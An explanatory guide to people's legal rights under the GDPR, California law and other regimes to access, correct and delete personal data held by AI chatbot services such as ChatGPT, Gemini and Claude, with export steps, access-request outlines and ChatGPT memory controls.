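# Access, correction and deletion of personal data in AI chatbots: the legal rights and how they work in practice

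## What a chatbot service holds about a person, and what the law lets that person ask

People tell AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude a great deal, including their symptoms, debts, quarrels and drafts of letters they never send, and the companies keep much of it. Data protection laws give people rights over what a company keeps about them, chiefly the rights to see it, correct it and have the company delete it. Most chatbot services also offer settings that do some of this, but the settings do not always match the legal rights. Those rights still apply if a service has no setting for them or removes one in a redesign.

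Two laws have shaped the field most. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in 2018, and its voters extended it in 2020. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's (CPPA) *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the CCPA was the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the United States.

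The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person can be identifiable indirectly, through an account number, a location or an online identifier. California law uses the term "personal information", which extends to households and expressly covers inferences about someone's preferences and characteristics. This matters for assistants that draw conclusions about their users. Both definitions cover a question typed into a chatbot account.

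### Where one message goes

A woman in Lyon opens ChatGPT on her own account and types, "Since I started the new blood pressure tablets my ankles swell. Can I still run the half marathon in April?" She attaches a PDF of her latest blood test, which carries her name and her doctor's. OpenAI describes what it does with this information in its *Europe privacy policy*, updated on August 24, 2026.

She can easily see some of the copies. The question and the answer go into her chat history, the stored text of past conversations in her account, which she can reopen at any time. The PDF becomes an uploaded file, which she can usually reach from the same conversation. The service may also use the message for its memory, the information about her that it draws from chats and other sources and uses in later chats. It may store a saved memory, a single item such as "takes blood pressure medication",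 or work the fact into a memory summary, a running profile that it writes and updates from many chats. She can see at least part of this in the memory settings, but she did not write it and may never have looked.

When she uses connected apps, copies of her data exist outside the service. If she has linked her calendar, the assistant can look up the race date there, and OpenAI treats data from connected services as part of the content she provides. When she shares information with one of OpenAI's outside search or shopping partners, the partner's terms apply to whatever it keeps. She can open her calendar but not the partner's records.

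OpenAI also keeps data that does not appear in the conversation. With every message, it logs her internet address, browser, device identifiers, the date and time, and an approximate location that it works out from the internet address. On the Free and Go plans, it records which ads she views or engages with.

The same goes for safety records, which are the flags and risk scores that automated checks for abuse or danger attach to messages. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the published policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026 and found that safety scores may persist for seven years. He recommends that companies notify users when they escalate a conversation for review, or give them an audit log, which suggests that users currently learn little about these reviews. Because he did not audit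 the companies' systems, his comparison shows what they reserve the right to do but not how often they do it.

All five companies also reserve the right to have people read the message. As of late 2026, OpenAI's help page lists four reasons its staff or contractors may look at a user's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Of the five services that Christakis studied, only Gemini warned users of human review in the chat interface. Copies that reviewers have seen can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes the chat. The runner cannot tell from her account whether anyone has read her message.

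The message may also enter a training set, the text a company uses to train its next models. All five services used consumer chats for this by default in February 2026. OpenAI de-identifies the chats it trains on, meaning it no longer links them to the user or her account. She can check whether her training setting is on, but not whether this message was included.

During training, a model learns its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Nobody can look up a particular person in the weights, but models sometimes repeat personal details from their training data. *Large language models and data protection*, an August 2024 explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, describes this risk. Regulators disagree on whether the weights themselves contain personal data.

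The company also holds information about her that she never typed. Advertisers may tell OpenAI what she bought from them. If a friend connects a phone's address book, OpenAI receives her number and checks the numbers in it against its users, so it can hold contact details of people who have never used its services. It also trains its models on public web pages. Privacy International objects that the people who wrote those pages, or appear in them, did not know about this use or agree to it. A person's rights therefore do not depend on having an account with a chatbot company, but someone without one has no settings menu and can only make a written request.

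### Who has to answer

Under the GDPR, the controller must answer people's requests about their personal data. The controller is the body that decides why and how to use the data, while a processor handles it on the controller's instructions. The type of chatbot account usually determines whether the provider is a controller or a processor.

OpenAI is the controller for the runner's personal account because it makes the decisions about her data. The specific company is OpenAI Ireland Limited, in Dublin, for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and OpenAI OpCo, LLC, in San Francisco, for everyone else, including British users. If she types the same message into a ChatGPT Enterprise account that her employer provides, the employer is the one that chose the service and decides what staff may do with it. OpenAI processes the content on the employer's behalf under a customer agreement,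 and its privacy policy excludes that content. She therefore has to ask her employer for a copy.

The administrators of a business account may control her account and read its content, so the organization she must ask may already know about the tablets. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. An account that she opened herself with a work email address is harder to classify. OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists, so that the employer can bring it into the business workspace. It would help her to check which kind of account she has before she writes to anyone.

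California makes the same distinction, but uses the terms "business" and "service provider". *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, the state Attorney General's official guidance, explains that a service provider may turn down a request that a person sends to it directly. The person can ask the provider to name the business it works for, but according to the guidance, finding out may be difficult or impossible. The statute's section on deletion, in a copy published by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also lets service providers turn down direct requests.

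Unlike the GDPR, the CCPA generally doesn't cover nonprofit organisations or government agencies. A student with a chatbot account from a California state university may find that the AI company refers a data request to the university and that the university has no duty under the CCPA to answer it. Under the GDPR, a public authority can be a controller, so the student could exercise their rights against the university.

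The doctor named on the blood test also has rights. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so the runner takes on no duties by uploading the PDF. OpenAI does have duties, and the doctor may write to it to exercise those rights. The runner's right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, which gives a company grounds to black out other people's details.

### The rights under the GDPR

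The GDPR covers anyone in the EU to whom a company offers its service, whether or not they pay for it. Articles 15 to 22 set out the rights, and Article 12 sets one procedure for all of them. The controller must report what it has done about a request within one month of receiving it. It may take two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. If it decides not to act, it must explain why within the same month and tell the person that they can complain to a supervisory authority (the national data protection regulator) or go to court.

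Requests are free. The controller may charge a reasonable fee or refuse only if it can prove that requests are manifestly unfounded or excessive, in particular because someone keeps repeating them. It may ask for further proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing, which should seldom happen when the request comes from a logged-in account. If the controller can no longer connect data to anybody, Article 11 lets it decline a request if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person, unless the person supplies information that makes the match possible.

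Under the right of access in Article 15, the controller must confirm whether it holds data about a person, give them a copy, and explain what it uses the data for, who has received it, how long it will keep it and, if the data came from someone else, what it knows about the source. A formal request for all this is called an access request. The article doesn't distinguish between data shown on the user's screen and data held behind it, so on its wording the person can ask for logs and safety flags as well as conversations.

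Article 16, on rectification, lets a person have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own.

The right to erasure in Article 17, often called the "right to be forgotten", applies only on certain grounds. The data may no longer be necessary for their original purpose, the person may have withdrawn the consent on which the company relied or successfully objected to the processing, the company may have used the data unlawfully, a law may require erasure, or the company may have collected the data from a child through an online service. Even then, there are exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archives and research, and legal claims. A lawsuit triggers the exception for legal claims and can also lead to a legal hold, a duty to preserve data for the court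 that overrides normal deletion.

Article 18 lets a person ask the controller to restrict the use of their data. The controller may then keep storing the data but do little else with it while, for instance, it checks a disputed fact or weighs an objection. People rarely hear of this right, but it makes sense to ask for it when a correction will take time. Article 19 requires the controller to tell everyone who has received the data about any correction, erasure or restriction, unless that proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to name those recipients if the person asks.

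The last two rights depend on the legal basis, the justification that the GDPR requires for every use of personal data. OpenAI relies on its contract with the user when it answers a question, on consent when it personalises ads for European users, and on "legitimate interests" when it trains models. A company can rely on legitimate interests without asking anyone, provided that its interest is real and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Article 20, on portability, entitles the runner to receive her data in a structured, machine-readable format that she can take to a competitor. It covers only data that she provided, and only where the legal basis is consent or contract. Her prompts and her PDF qualify, but a profile that the service inferred about her probably does not, because she did not provide it.

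Article 21 gives a person the right to object to uses of their data that rest on legitimate interests or a public task, which the right to portability does not cover. The person must give grounds that relate to their particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override theirs or needs the data for legal claims. The right to object to direct marketing is absolute. Article 21 is also the main legal means chatbot users have to oppose training on their data.

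National laws may narrow any of these rights for purposes such as security or criminal investigation. The EU is considering amending the GDPR, but the articles above are in force as of December 2026.

### The rights under California law

The CCPA protects California residents, including those who are temporarily out of the state. It applies only to for-profit businesses that have annual revenue of at least $26.625 million (the threshold since January 1, 2025), or that buy, sell or share the data of 100,000 or more residents or households, or that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. The large chatbot companies easily meet these criteria. A small start-up with a companion app may not, and would then have no obligations to Californians under this law. The GDPR has no such threshold.

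The CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026, require a business to confirm within 10 business days that it has received a request to know, delete or correct, and to answer within 45 calendar days. The business can take another 45 days if it gives notice and a reason. The first 45 days start when the request arrives, however long the identity check takes, but a business that cannot verify the person within that time may refuse the request.

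The right to know is California's version of access. It covers the specific pieces of data as well as their categories, sources, purposes and recipients. A person can use it free of charge twice in any 12 months. The answer must cover the previous 12 months. If the person asks, it must go back further, to January 1, 2022 at the earliest, unless the business can explain in detail why that is impossible or disproportionate. Businesses must not send certain items, including social security numbers, health insurance numbers and passwords, and instead confirm that they hold them. The regulations let a company meet its duty through a self-service portal, but only if the portal discloses everything the person is entitled to receive.

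A business may refuse a correction if it concludes, based on all the circumstances, that the information is more likely than not accurate. If the business did not produce the information and has no documents to support it, the person's word may be enough to show that it is wrong. The business may delete the disputed information instead of correcting it, as long as the deletion does not harm the person. It must also ensure that corrected information stays corrected. In the regulations' example, a company that buys updates from data brokers must stop the next delivery from restoring the error.

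Deletion has more exceptions than any other right in the CCPA. A business may keep data that it needs to provide the service, protect security, fix errors, exercise free speech or comply with the law, among other purposes. The exception most open to interpretation allows internal uses that match the consumer's reasonable expectations. A chatbot company could argue that training falls under it, since every large provider trains on chats and discloses it. But Christakis describes interfaces that invite intimacy over fine print that few users will read, so the disclosure is poor evidence that people expect a medical question to become training material. The regulations also let a business delay deletion from backups until it restores or next uses them, and count de-identifying data as a form of deletion.

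Until the end of 2026, a business also need not delete information that it collected from a third party. From January 1, 2027, SB 923 will extend the deletion right to information that a company collected about a person from any source, subject to the same exceptions. The CPPA, which now also goes by CalPrivacy, sponsored the bill and announced its passage in *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026). *California Legislation End of Session Check In*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, lists the bill as signed. Governor Newsom signed it on September 27, according to Margau's guide for businesses, *Handling Deletion Requests Under the CCPA*.

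The CCPA right to opt out of the "sale or sharing" of personal data does not stop a company from training its own models on its own users' chats. Such training is not a sale, and "sharing" in the CCPA means passing data on for advertising that follows people across different websites. OpenAI states that it does not sell user data or share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. A separate right to limit the use of sensitive information, such as health data, comes closer to keeping chats out of training. But one of its exceptions covers maintaining or improving the quality of a product, and a company would surely invoke it. Businesses have at most 15 business days to act on either request.

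| Request | GDPR deadline | GDPR main exception or limit | CCPA deadline | CCPA main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the data | One month, plus two | Rights and freedoms of other people | 45 days, plus 45 | Two requests in 12 months; identity unverified |
| Correction | One month, plus two | Data must be inaccurate or incomplete | 45 days, plus 45 | Data more likely accurate than not |
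| Deletion | One month, plus two | Legal duties, legal claims, free expression | 45 days, plus 45 | Third-party data (until January 1, 2027); security; expected internal uses |
| Notice to recipients | None of its own | Impossible or disproportionate effort | None of its own | Impossible or disproportionate effort |
| Portable copy | One month, plus two | Only data the person provided, under consent or contract | 45 days, plus 45 | As for a copy |
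| Freeze (GDPR) or limit on sensitive data (CCPA) | One month, plus two | Legal claims, other people's rights | 15 business days | Providing, securing or improving the service |
| Objection (GDPR) or opt-out of sale and sharing (CCPA) | One month, plus two | Compelling grounds; none against direct marketing | 15 business days | Company does not sell or share the data |

### Elsewhere

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, in an amended version called the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). The rights and the one-month deadline are the same, but since 2025 an Act of Parliament has required controllers to make only a reasonable and proportionate search for the data. Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, gives rights of access, correction, deletion and portability, and allows 15 days for a full statement of the data. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act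 of 2023 gives rights of access, correction and erasure but not portability, and under rules the government published in November 2025, those rights take effect only in May 2027. South Koreans can demand access, correction, deletion and a halt to processing, generally within ten days, and OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* directs them to a separate addendum.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Roughly twenty states have passed their own, and the rights they grant differ. Utah's law, as Margau notes, gained a right to correct only in July 2026. An adult in a state without such a law has no general statutory right to see, correct or delete what a chatbot company holds. That person can still use the company's own settings or send a request through a channel such as OpenAI's privacy portal, which the company may answer as it sees fit. The Federal Trade Commission can also enforce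 the company's published promises if they prove deceptive. A federal children's privacy law gives parents of children under 13 the right to review and delete what an online service has collected from the child.

### Which right fits which store

Chat history and uploaded files are the simplest case. The runner provided them and can see them, and the rights to access, portability and deletion all apply under either law. The right to correction is of little use here, because the record that she blamed the tablets is accurate even if her shoes turn out to be the cause.

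The right to correction is especially useful for a chatbot's memory. If an assistant wrongly infers from a user's question about ankles that she has heart failure, she can ask the company to correct it under Article 16 of the GDPR or under the CCPA. California's requirement that companies keep a correction in place could matter more than its drafters foresaw, because a service that rebuilds its memory summary from the same old chats may bring the error back, just as a data broker's update would. Californians' right to delete such an inference is less certain in the last weeks of 2026, because the law covers data "collected from" the user and it is debatable whether that includes inferences. Wider wording that takes effect in January 2027 should settle the point in the user's favour.

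One request is not enough for connected apps. Article 19 requires the AI company to pass a correction or deletion on to anyone it disclosed the data to, but the calendar company and the shopping partner are controllers in their own right and hold their own copies. She has to write to them separately if she wants those copies deleted.

Access is the useful right for logs and safety records, because an access request may be the only way to learn what they contain. Deletion requests will often fail. California law has an explicit exception for security. The GDPR has no exception by that name, but a company can argue that the first ground for erasure, that the data are no longer necessary, doesn't apply because it still needs the records to prevent abuse. If the person objects to the processing, the company can offer the same reason as a compelling ground for continuing.

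The two laws differ most on reviewers' copies and training sets. Under the Californian regulations, properly de-identifying a chat counts as deleting it. Under the GDPR, the chat is still personal data if anyone can identify the person, directly or indirectly, so unlinking it from an account is not enough when the text contains a blood test with a name at the top. Even then, the person faces a practical obstacle, because under Article 11 the company can answer that it has no means of finding their copy. An objection therefore works best before the message enters the training set. Californians have no equivalent right to object and depend on the setting the company provides for opting out of training.

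The rights of access, correction and deletion are hard to apply to model weights. The California Legislature left open whether they apply when it specified in a 2024 bill, AB 1008, that personal information can exist in various formats. Privacy International believes AI companies struggle to honour data rights at all because of how language models work. OpenAI accepts requests to correct or remove false statements about a person in ChatGPT's answers, and says it will consider them in the light of "applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models". The right to rectification, however, contains no exception for corrections that a controller finds technically difficult.

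## Getting a copy of the data

People can get a copy of the data a chatbot company holds about them by exporting it from the app's settings or by sending the company an access request. An export takes a few clicks and often arrives the same day, but it contains only what the company has chosen to include. An access request, sent by email or web form, covers everything the law entitles the person to see, but the answer may take a month or longer.

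An export is enough for most purposes. The runner in Lyon can use one to show her doctor what she asked about her tablets, move her chats to another service, or keep a record before she deletes them. An access request is useful for finding out what the app does not show, such as which companies have received her data or whether a safety check flagged her message. It is also the only route for people who have never had an account. Someone who wants both is better off exporting first and then requesting what is missing, because this makes it harder for the company to answer by pointing to the export button.

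### Exporting chats

When ChatGPT users request a copy of their data, OpenAI sends them a download link by email or text message. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, as of December 2, 2026, the link can take up to seven days to arrive and expires after 24 hours, so a user who misses it may have to start again. Users can also request a copy through the Privacy Portal, OpenAI's web form for data requests, which helps those who can no longer sign in. OpenAI does not offer the export in Business, Enterprise or Healthcare workspaces, where users have to ask the workspace owner. People who move a personal workspace into their employer's may not be able to export their data afterwards, so it is safer to export first.

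Gemini users export their data through Google Takeout, which covers most Google products, and can easily select the wrong box. According to Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*, as of April 30, 2026, the box labelled "Gemini" covers Gems, which are customised versions of the assistant. The chats, uploads and generated media come under "My Activity". The University of Michigan tells its Gemini users to expect the chats as an HTML file, which opens in a browser.

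Claude users can export their data from the website or the desktop program, but not from the phone apps. As of November 27, 2026, Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* lists conversations, account data and voice recordings among the contents, but not the original uploaded files. If the runner had asked Claude about her ankles, her export would contain the question but not the PDF of her blood test. Anthropic doesn't state the file format, but a personal blog post, *export claude projects data*, describes a ZIP of files in JSON, a plain-text format that other programs can read.

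As of September 10, 2026, Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* lists three exports of Copilot history, one for the Copilot apps, one for Copilot Chat, and one for Copilot inside programs such as Word and Outlook.

Meta puts data from its AI app, website and glasses into one export. As of September 21, 2026, Meta could take up to 30 days to send the download link, which is close to the GDPR's one-month limit. Chats with shops that use Meta's AI to answer customers are handled separately. In July 2025, Meta told users to type "/download-ai-info" in the chat to get a copy.

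| Service and date | Steps | Format | Wait | Time to download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, December 2, 2026 | Profile menu > Settings > Data controls > Export > Confirm export | ZIP with JSON and CSV files and a viewer | Up to 7 days | 24 hours |
| Gemini, April 30, 2026 | Google Takeout > Deselect all > My Activity > All activity data included > Deselect all > Gemini Apps > OK > Next step > choose delivery and file type > Create export | ZIP or TGZ archive with an HTML file | Hours to days, usually the same day | 7 days |
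| Claude, November 27, 2026 | Settings > Privacy > Export data | ZIP of JSON files | "Small delay" | 24 hours; the link may work only once |
| Copilot apps, September 10, 2026 | Privacy dashboard > Privacy > Empower your productivity > Copilot > Your Copilot app activity history > Copilot apps > Export all activity history | CSV | None | Downloads directly |
| Meta AI website, September 21, 2026 | Profile picture > Settings > Data & privacy > Manage your information > Download your information > Create export > choose a profile > Export to device > choose data and format > Start export | HTML or JSON | Up to 30 days | 4 days |

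### Inside a ChatGPT export

OpenAI's ZIP file includes a viewer, index.html, that opens in the user's browser. Users can search their conversations there and read explanations of the files without anything leaving their computer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that offers a tool for analysing people's ChatGPT use, says the ZIP also contains images, audio and billing records, and that large accounts get several conversation files. Unlike OpenAI's viewer, Epoch's tool sends the conversation file off the user's computer.

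Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, describe the files in more detail, based on exports from 300 users. The conversation file records when each message was created and which model the user was talking to. The model's name could matter to someone who wants to dispute bad advice, because OpenAI may have replaced the model since. Two other files list the answers the user rated and the conversations they shared with other people. A profile file holds details such as the user's name, phone number and email address. The export also includes uploaded files and images that ChatGPT generated.

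The conversation file also shows when ChatGPT saved a memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how to find these entries. ChatGPT stores memories using a separate program, or tool, called "bio". Each time the tool saves something, it adds a message with the words "model set context updated" to the conversation record. A field called "parent" links that message to an earlier one, which contains the text that ChatGPT sent to the tool. The user's own message comes immediately before that. A user can therefore search her file for the phrase and learn what ChatGPT saved about her, when, and after which question. Dash and colleagues found 2,050 such entries in the exports of 80 people, and users had asked for very few of them.

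These entries record past saves, so they may include memories the user has since deleted. They may also leave out the memory summary, because its updates may not be tied to any single message.

### What an access request adds

A chat export contains little of the explanation that Article 15 of the GDPR requires, such as who receives the data, how long the company keeps it and where the data came from. The article also requires the company to disclose automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and the logic behind them. Privacy policies provide some of this information, but in general terms that cover all users.

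In January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Case C-154/21 that a controller must give the actual identity of the recipients of personal data. It may name only categories of recipients if it cannot identify them, or if it demonstrates that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Gawronski (2023) relies on this ruling against OpenAI in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*. A chatbot company would struggle to argue that it cannot identify its shopping or search partners.

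The copy should also include logs, safety flags and stored inferences that are not in the export. A company may hold answers the user has never seen. Google's *Export Gemini data*, which describes a tool for workplace administrators, explains that Gemini drafts three replies to each prompt and by default shows the user one. The administrator's export contains all three.

People disagree about how much of an AI system the right of access covers. *How to handle GDPR data access requests in AI-driven personal data processing*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that companies need not, in principle, hand over the model or the information it infers, because the GDPR protects trade secrets. That is reasonable for the model but much less convincing for an inference the company has stored under someone's name. A note such as "may have heart failure" in a memory summary is information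 about an identifiable person, and disclosing it reveals nothing about how the model works.

The essay also points out that a company with a lot of data about someone may ask them to specify what they want. A precise request avoids that delay. It could follow this outline:

1. Cite Article 15 of the GDPR, give the email address on the account, and offer to sign in as proof of identity.
2. Ask for all personal data that the export leaves out, and name the main kinds: device and location logs, memory summaries and other inferences, safety flags and risk scores, and records of any human review.
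3. Ask for the name of every recipient, citing Case C-154/21.
4. Ask how long the company keeps each kind of data, including copies that reviewers have seen.
5. Ask for the source of any data that came from somewhere else, such as advertisers, other users' address books or public web pages.
6. Ask whether the company has used the person's chats, or web pages about them, to train its models.
7. Ask about any automated decisions with serious effects, and how the company makes them.
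8. Ask the company to list anything it withholds and give the legal ground for each item.

OpenAI accepts such requests at dsar@openai.com. The "Download my data" option in its Privacy Portal seems to produce much the same ZIP file as the export, so people who want more than that should email their request. Anthropic's address is privacy@anthropic.com, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Californians can adapt the outline by citing their right to know and asking for data back to January 1, 2022.

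### Proving who is asking

A chat archive would be valuable to a blackmailer or a jealous partner. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used an AI model to classify 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found personal health information in 21% of them. A company that answers an impostor's access request by sending the archive causes the harm that data protection law is meant to prevent.

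Companies mostly rely on the login to protect exports. ChatGPT and Claude users must be signed in to open the download link, and Meta users need their password or access to the email address on the account. Google makes people in its Advanced Protection Program, which adds account security, wait two days for their archive. The delay may give the real owner time to notice a request they didn't make. Microsoft downloads the Copilot file straight to the device. None of this would stop someone holding the owner's unlocked phone, because it usually gives access to both the chatbot account and the email inbox.

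Companies check written requests more closely because anyone can send one. OpenAI's privacy policy, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, allows it to ask for additional personal data if the sender has no account or if it suspects fraud. It refuses requests from people it cannot verify. This is hardest on people who have never used ChatGPT, because they have no login to show and may have to give OpenAI more information to find out what it already has. Since the GDPR allows companies to ask for more information only when they have reasonable doubt about the requester's identity, people can offer something less revealing before they send a passport scan.

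### How well the two routes work

Exports work for many people. Some of the best evidence comes from data donation, in which people obtain their own data from a company and give it to researchers. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They explained how to request the data, built a website to receive it, and paid $5 for the conversations and a little more for other files. They collected 138,000 conversations dating from December 2022 to January 2026. Zaman and Hoque used a larger donated set from February 2026, made up of 202,590 conversations uploaded by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

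Researchers like the method because it does not depend on what the company chooses to publish. It also reduces a distortion in earlier collections such as WildChat, whose users knew from the start that researchers would see their chats and may have held back. Donors had written most of their messages before they heard of the study. But they also handed over information about friends, patients and colleagues who had not agreed to share it. Software replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic labels in the set that Zaman and Hoque used, but Karnam and colleagues acknowledge that conversations may identify people even without the profile file.

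Karnam and colleagues describe their participants as using the GDPR's right of access, although 149 of the 300 lived in the United States. The largest group in the other study lived in India, where the statutory right of access is not yet in force. The export is therefore available to some people who do not yet have a legal right of access. But a study of donated exports includes only people whose export arrived. In *ChatGPT Export Data to Email Not Working*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users complained in October 2025 that they had not received their links. Neither research team could compare the exports with everything OpenAI held about the donors.

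OpenAI's own figures also suggest that requests rarely fail. California requires companies that handle the data of ten million or more residents to publish an annual count of requests, and OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) covers users worldwide.

| Requests to OpenAI in 2024 | Received | Denied | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 1,633,986 | 534 | 0.03% |
| Deletion | 751,976 | 12,728 | 1.7% |
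| Correction | 76,626 | 1,066 | 1.4% |

OpenAI took less than 72 hours on average to respond to each type of request. The only reason it gives as an example for denying requests is that it could not verify the account. As of June 9, 2026, the date on the page, it had published no figures for 2025.

These totals are little help in understanding formal requests, because OpenAI does not separate them from the requests that people make with a few clicks in the app. Google counts the two separately. According to its *California Privacy Rights Report*, people used its download tool about 9 million times across all its products in 2025, while only 520 contacted the company with a request to know. The tool took less than a day on average, and the written requests took 14 days. xAI, the maker of Grok, also counts the two separately and reported 229,589 downloads in 2025, with no denials. If OpenAI's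 mix were like Google's, fewer than a hundred of its 1.6 million access requests would have been written ones, and it could have denied them all without exceeding its total of 534 denials.

OpenAI also counts a request it completed "in whole or in part" as successful. The 1,633,452 successes could therefore include someone who asked for safety flags, training data and the recipients of their data, and received only a ZIP file of chats. Complaints to regulators suggest that access is a common problem across the economy. The essay on the OECD site reports that access requests drew the largest share of data protection complaints in 2022, at 42% in Ireland and about 37% in Britain.

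Lukasz Olejnik, an independent privacy researcher, has left the fullest public record of a written request to a chatbot company. On March 27, 2023, after ChatGPT produced a faulty biography of him, he emailed OpenAI to ask for all the data it held about him, from his use of the service and from outside sources. He also asked for a correction, which OpenAI said it could not make. On April 18, within the one-month deadline, OpenAI sent him a PDF that followed the headings of Article 15. It listed data that he could obtain, including account and billing details, IP address, chat history, uploads, support messages and forum activity.

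Gawronski, the lawyer who took the case to Poland's data protection regulator that August, argues that the reply only looked complete. OpenAI acknowledged that its training data included personal data but gave Olejnik no copy of any data about him. It described recipients by category and gave one sentence on sources, which mentioned public sources such as the internet and third parties it had vetted. When Olejnik asked for more, OpenAI sent links to a list of companies that process data for it and then, on June 7, general information about its models, sources and affiliates. Olejnik writes in *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity* that in three months he never received a comprehensible account of what OpenAI held about him.

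This is one side's account, though it quotes OpenAI's emails. Gawronski says the list of processors did not answer a question about recipients, but the GDPR's definition of a recipient is wide enough to include processors. The objection about training data is stronger, because a company can search its training text for a name, even if it then has to work out which of several people the name belongs to.

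Poland's regulator opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2023 (Reuters, *Poland investigates OpenAI over privacy concerns*). In May 2025 the regulator's president expected a decision within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). No report of the outcome seems to have appeared since.

Independent tests of what chatbot companies return have been rare since then. In *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* (2025), a blogger tested Google's self-service export in July 2025 and concluded that it barely met the legal standard. The blogger preferred ChatGPT's export because it keeps the details of each conversation. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how several chatbot companies answer the same formal access request.

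## Correcting or removing what the assistant remembers

A mistake in memory can affect every later answer, while a mistake in an old chat does little harm unless someone reopens it. In *Your AI chatbot keeps a file on you*, a 2025 Washington Post column, Fowler reported that ChatGPT's memory wrongly listed him as the owner of a spin studio. Users can correct or delete most such entries in a few seconds, but the same fact is often stored in several places, and most controls change only one of them.

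### How ChatGPT builds its memory

OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something, and ChatGPT could also add items on its own if they seemed useful. OpenAI conceded in *Dreaming*, its June 4, 2026 announcement of the current system, that the list tended to go out of date and that ChatGPT forgot anything not on it.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads many chats and selects what to remember. At first it only supplemented the saved list, but the version that OpenAI began releasing in June 2026, starting with paying subscribers in the United States, can work without the list. Users can read the highlights of what it has gathered in the memory summary. The process also revises entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to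 Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 27, 2026, memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, files in the user's Library, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions the user has written. Which sources it uses depends on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT looks for this context only when it is likely to improve an answer. It may also use remembered details to phrase a web search, so if it remembers the wrong home town, it may search for restaurants in that town.

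A user can check what ChatGPT remembers about her by reading the summary or by asking ChatGPT. She can also open Sources, a list that sometimes appears below a personalised answer and links to the chats, files, emails or saved memories that contributed to it. All three may be incomplete. OpenAI states that the summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers, and may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Sources may also omit some of what shaped an answer.

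### What each ChatGPT control changes

The controls are under Settings > Personalization > Memory, though some users will not see all of them. The table shows what they did as of October 27, 2026.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the memory summary | Changes what the summary says about the user | Chats, files, emails and separate saved memories |
| Don't mention this again | Reduces future references to the information | The original source |
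| Delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that item to personalise answers | Mentions in past chats; possibly a log, for up to 30 days |
| Delete and turn off memory | Deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and switches memory off | Past chats |
| Switch off Reference chat history | Schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | Saved memories and the chats themselves |
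| Delete a chat | Removes one source | Any saved memory that came from it |
| Disconnect an app | Ends ChatGPT's future access to the app | Past chats that already used its content |

The "Don't mention this again" option leaves the information in place, though it is easy to mistake for deletion. OpenAI promises only to reduce references to the information. The option suits a painful but true fact, such as a bereavement, better than a false one.

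"Delete and turn off memory" may delete less than its name suggests. OpenAI says it deletes the information "shown in the summary", but the summary is incomplete, and the company does not explain what happens to remembered details that the summary omits. OpenAI's promise is clearer for users who have the Reference chat history setting. If they switch it off, everything ChatGPT remembered from past chats is to be deleted within 30 days, though saved memories are not affected. Switching off Reference saved memories also switches off Reference chat history.

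Either way, the chats remain. If the user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from whatever is still in her history. Even with memory off, OpenAI can still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

Keeping something out of memory is easier than removing it. A temporary chat creates no memories, although it can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one that can be used for memory.

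### Correcting an outdated job title

Suppose the runner in Lyon worked as a pharmacy assistant until September 2026 and is now a training manager. ChatGPT keeps suggesting courses for pharmacy assistants. Her old job title appears in a saved memory, the memory summary, a chat from March about her pay, a chat from May about a difficult colleague, and a CV in her Library.

| Copy | What fixes it | How the old title can return |
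|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Edit it, or delete it and tell ChatGPT the new title | She uses the old CV in a new chat, and ChatGPT saves the title again |
| Memory summary | Highlight the sentence and enter the new title | ChatGPT updates the summary from the old chats or the CV |
| The two chats | Delete them | A saved memory from either chat survives |
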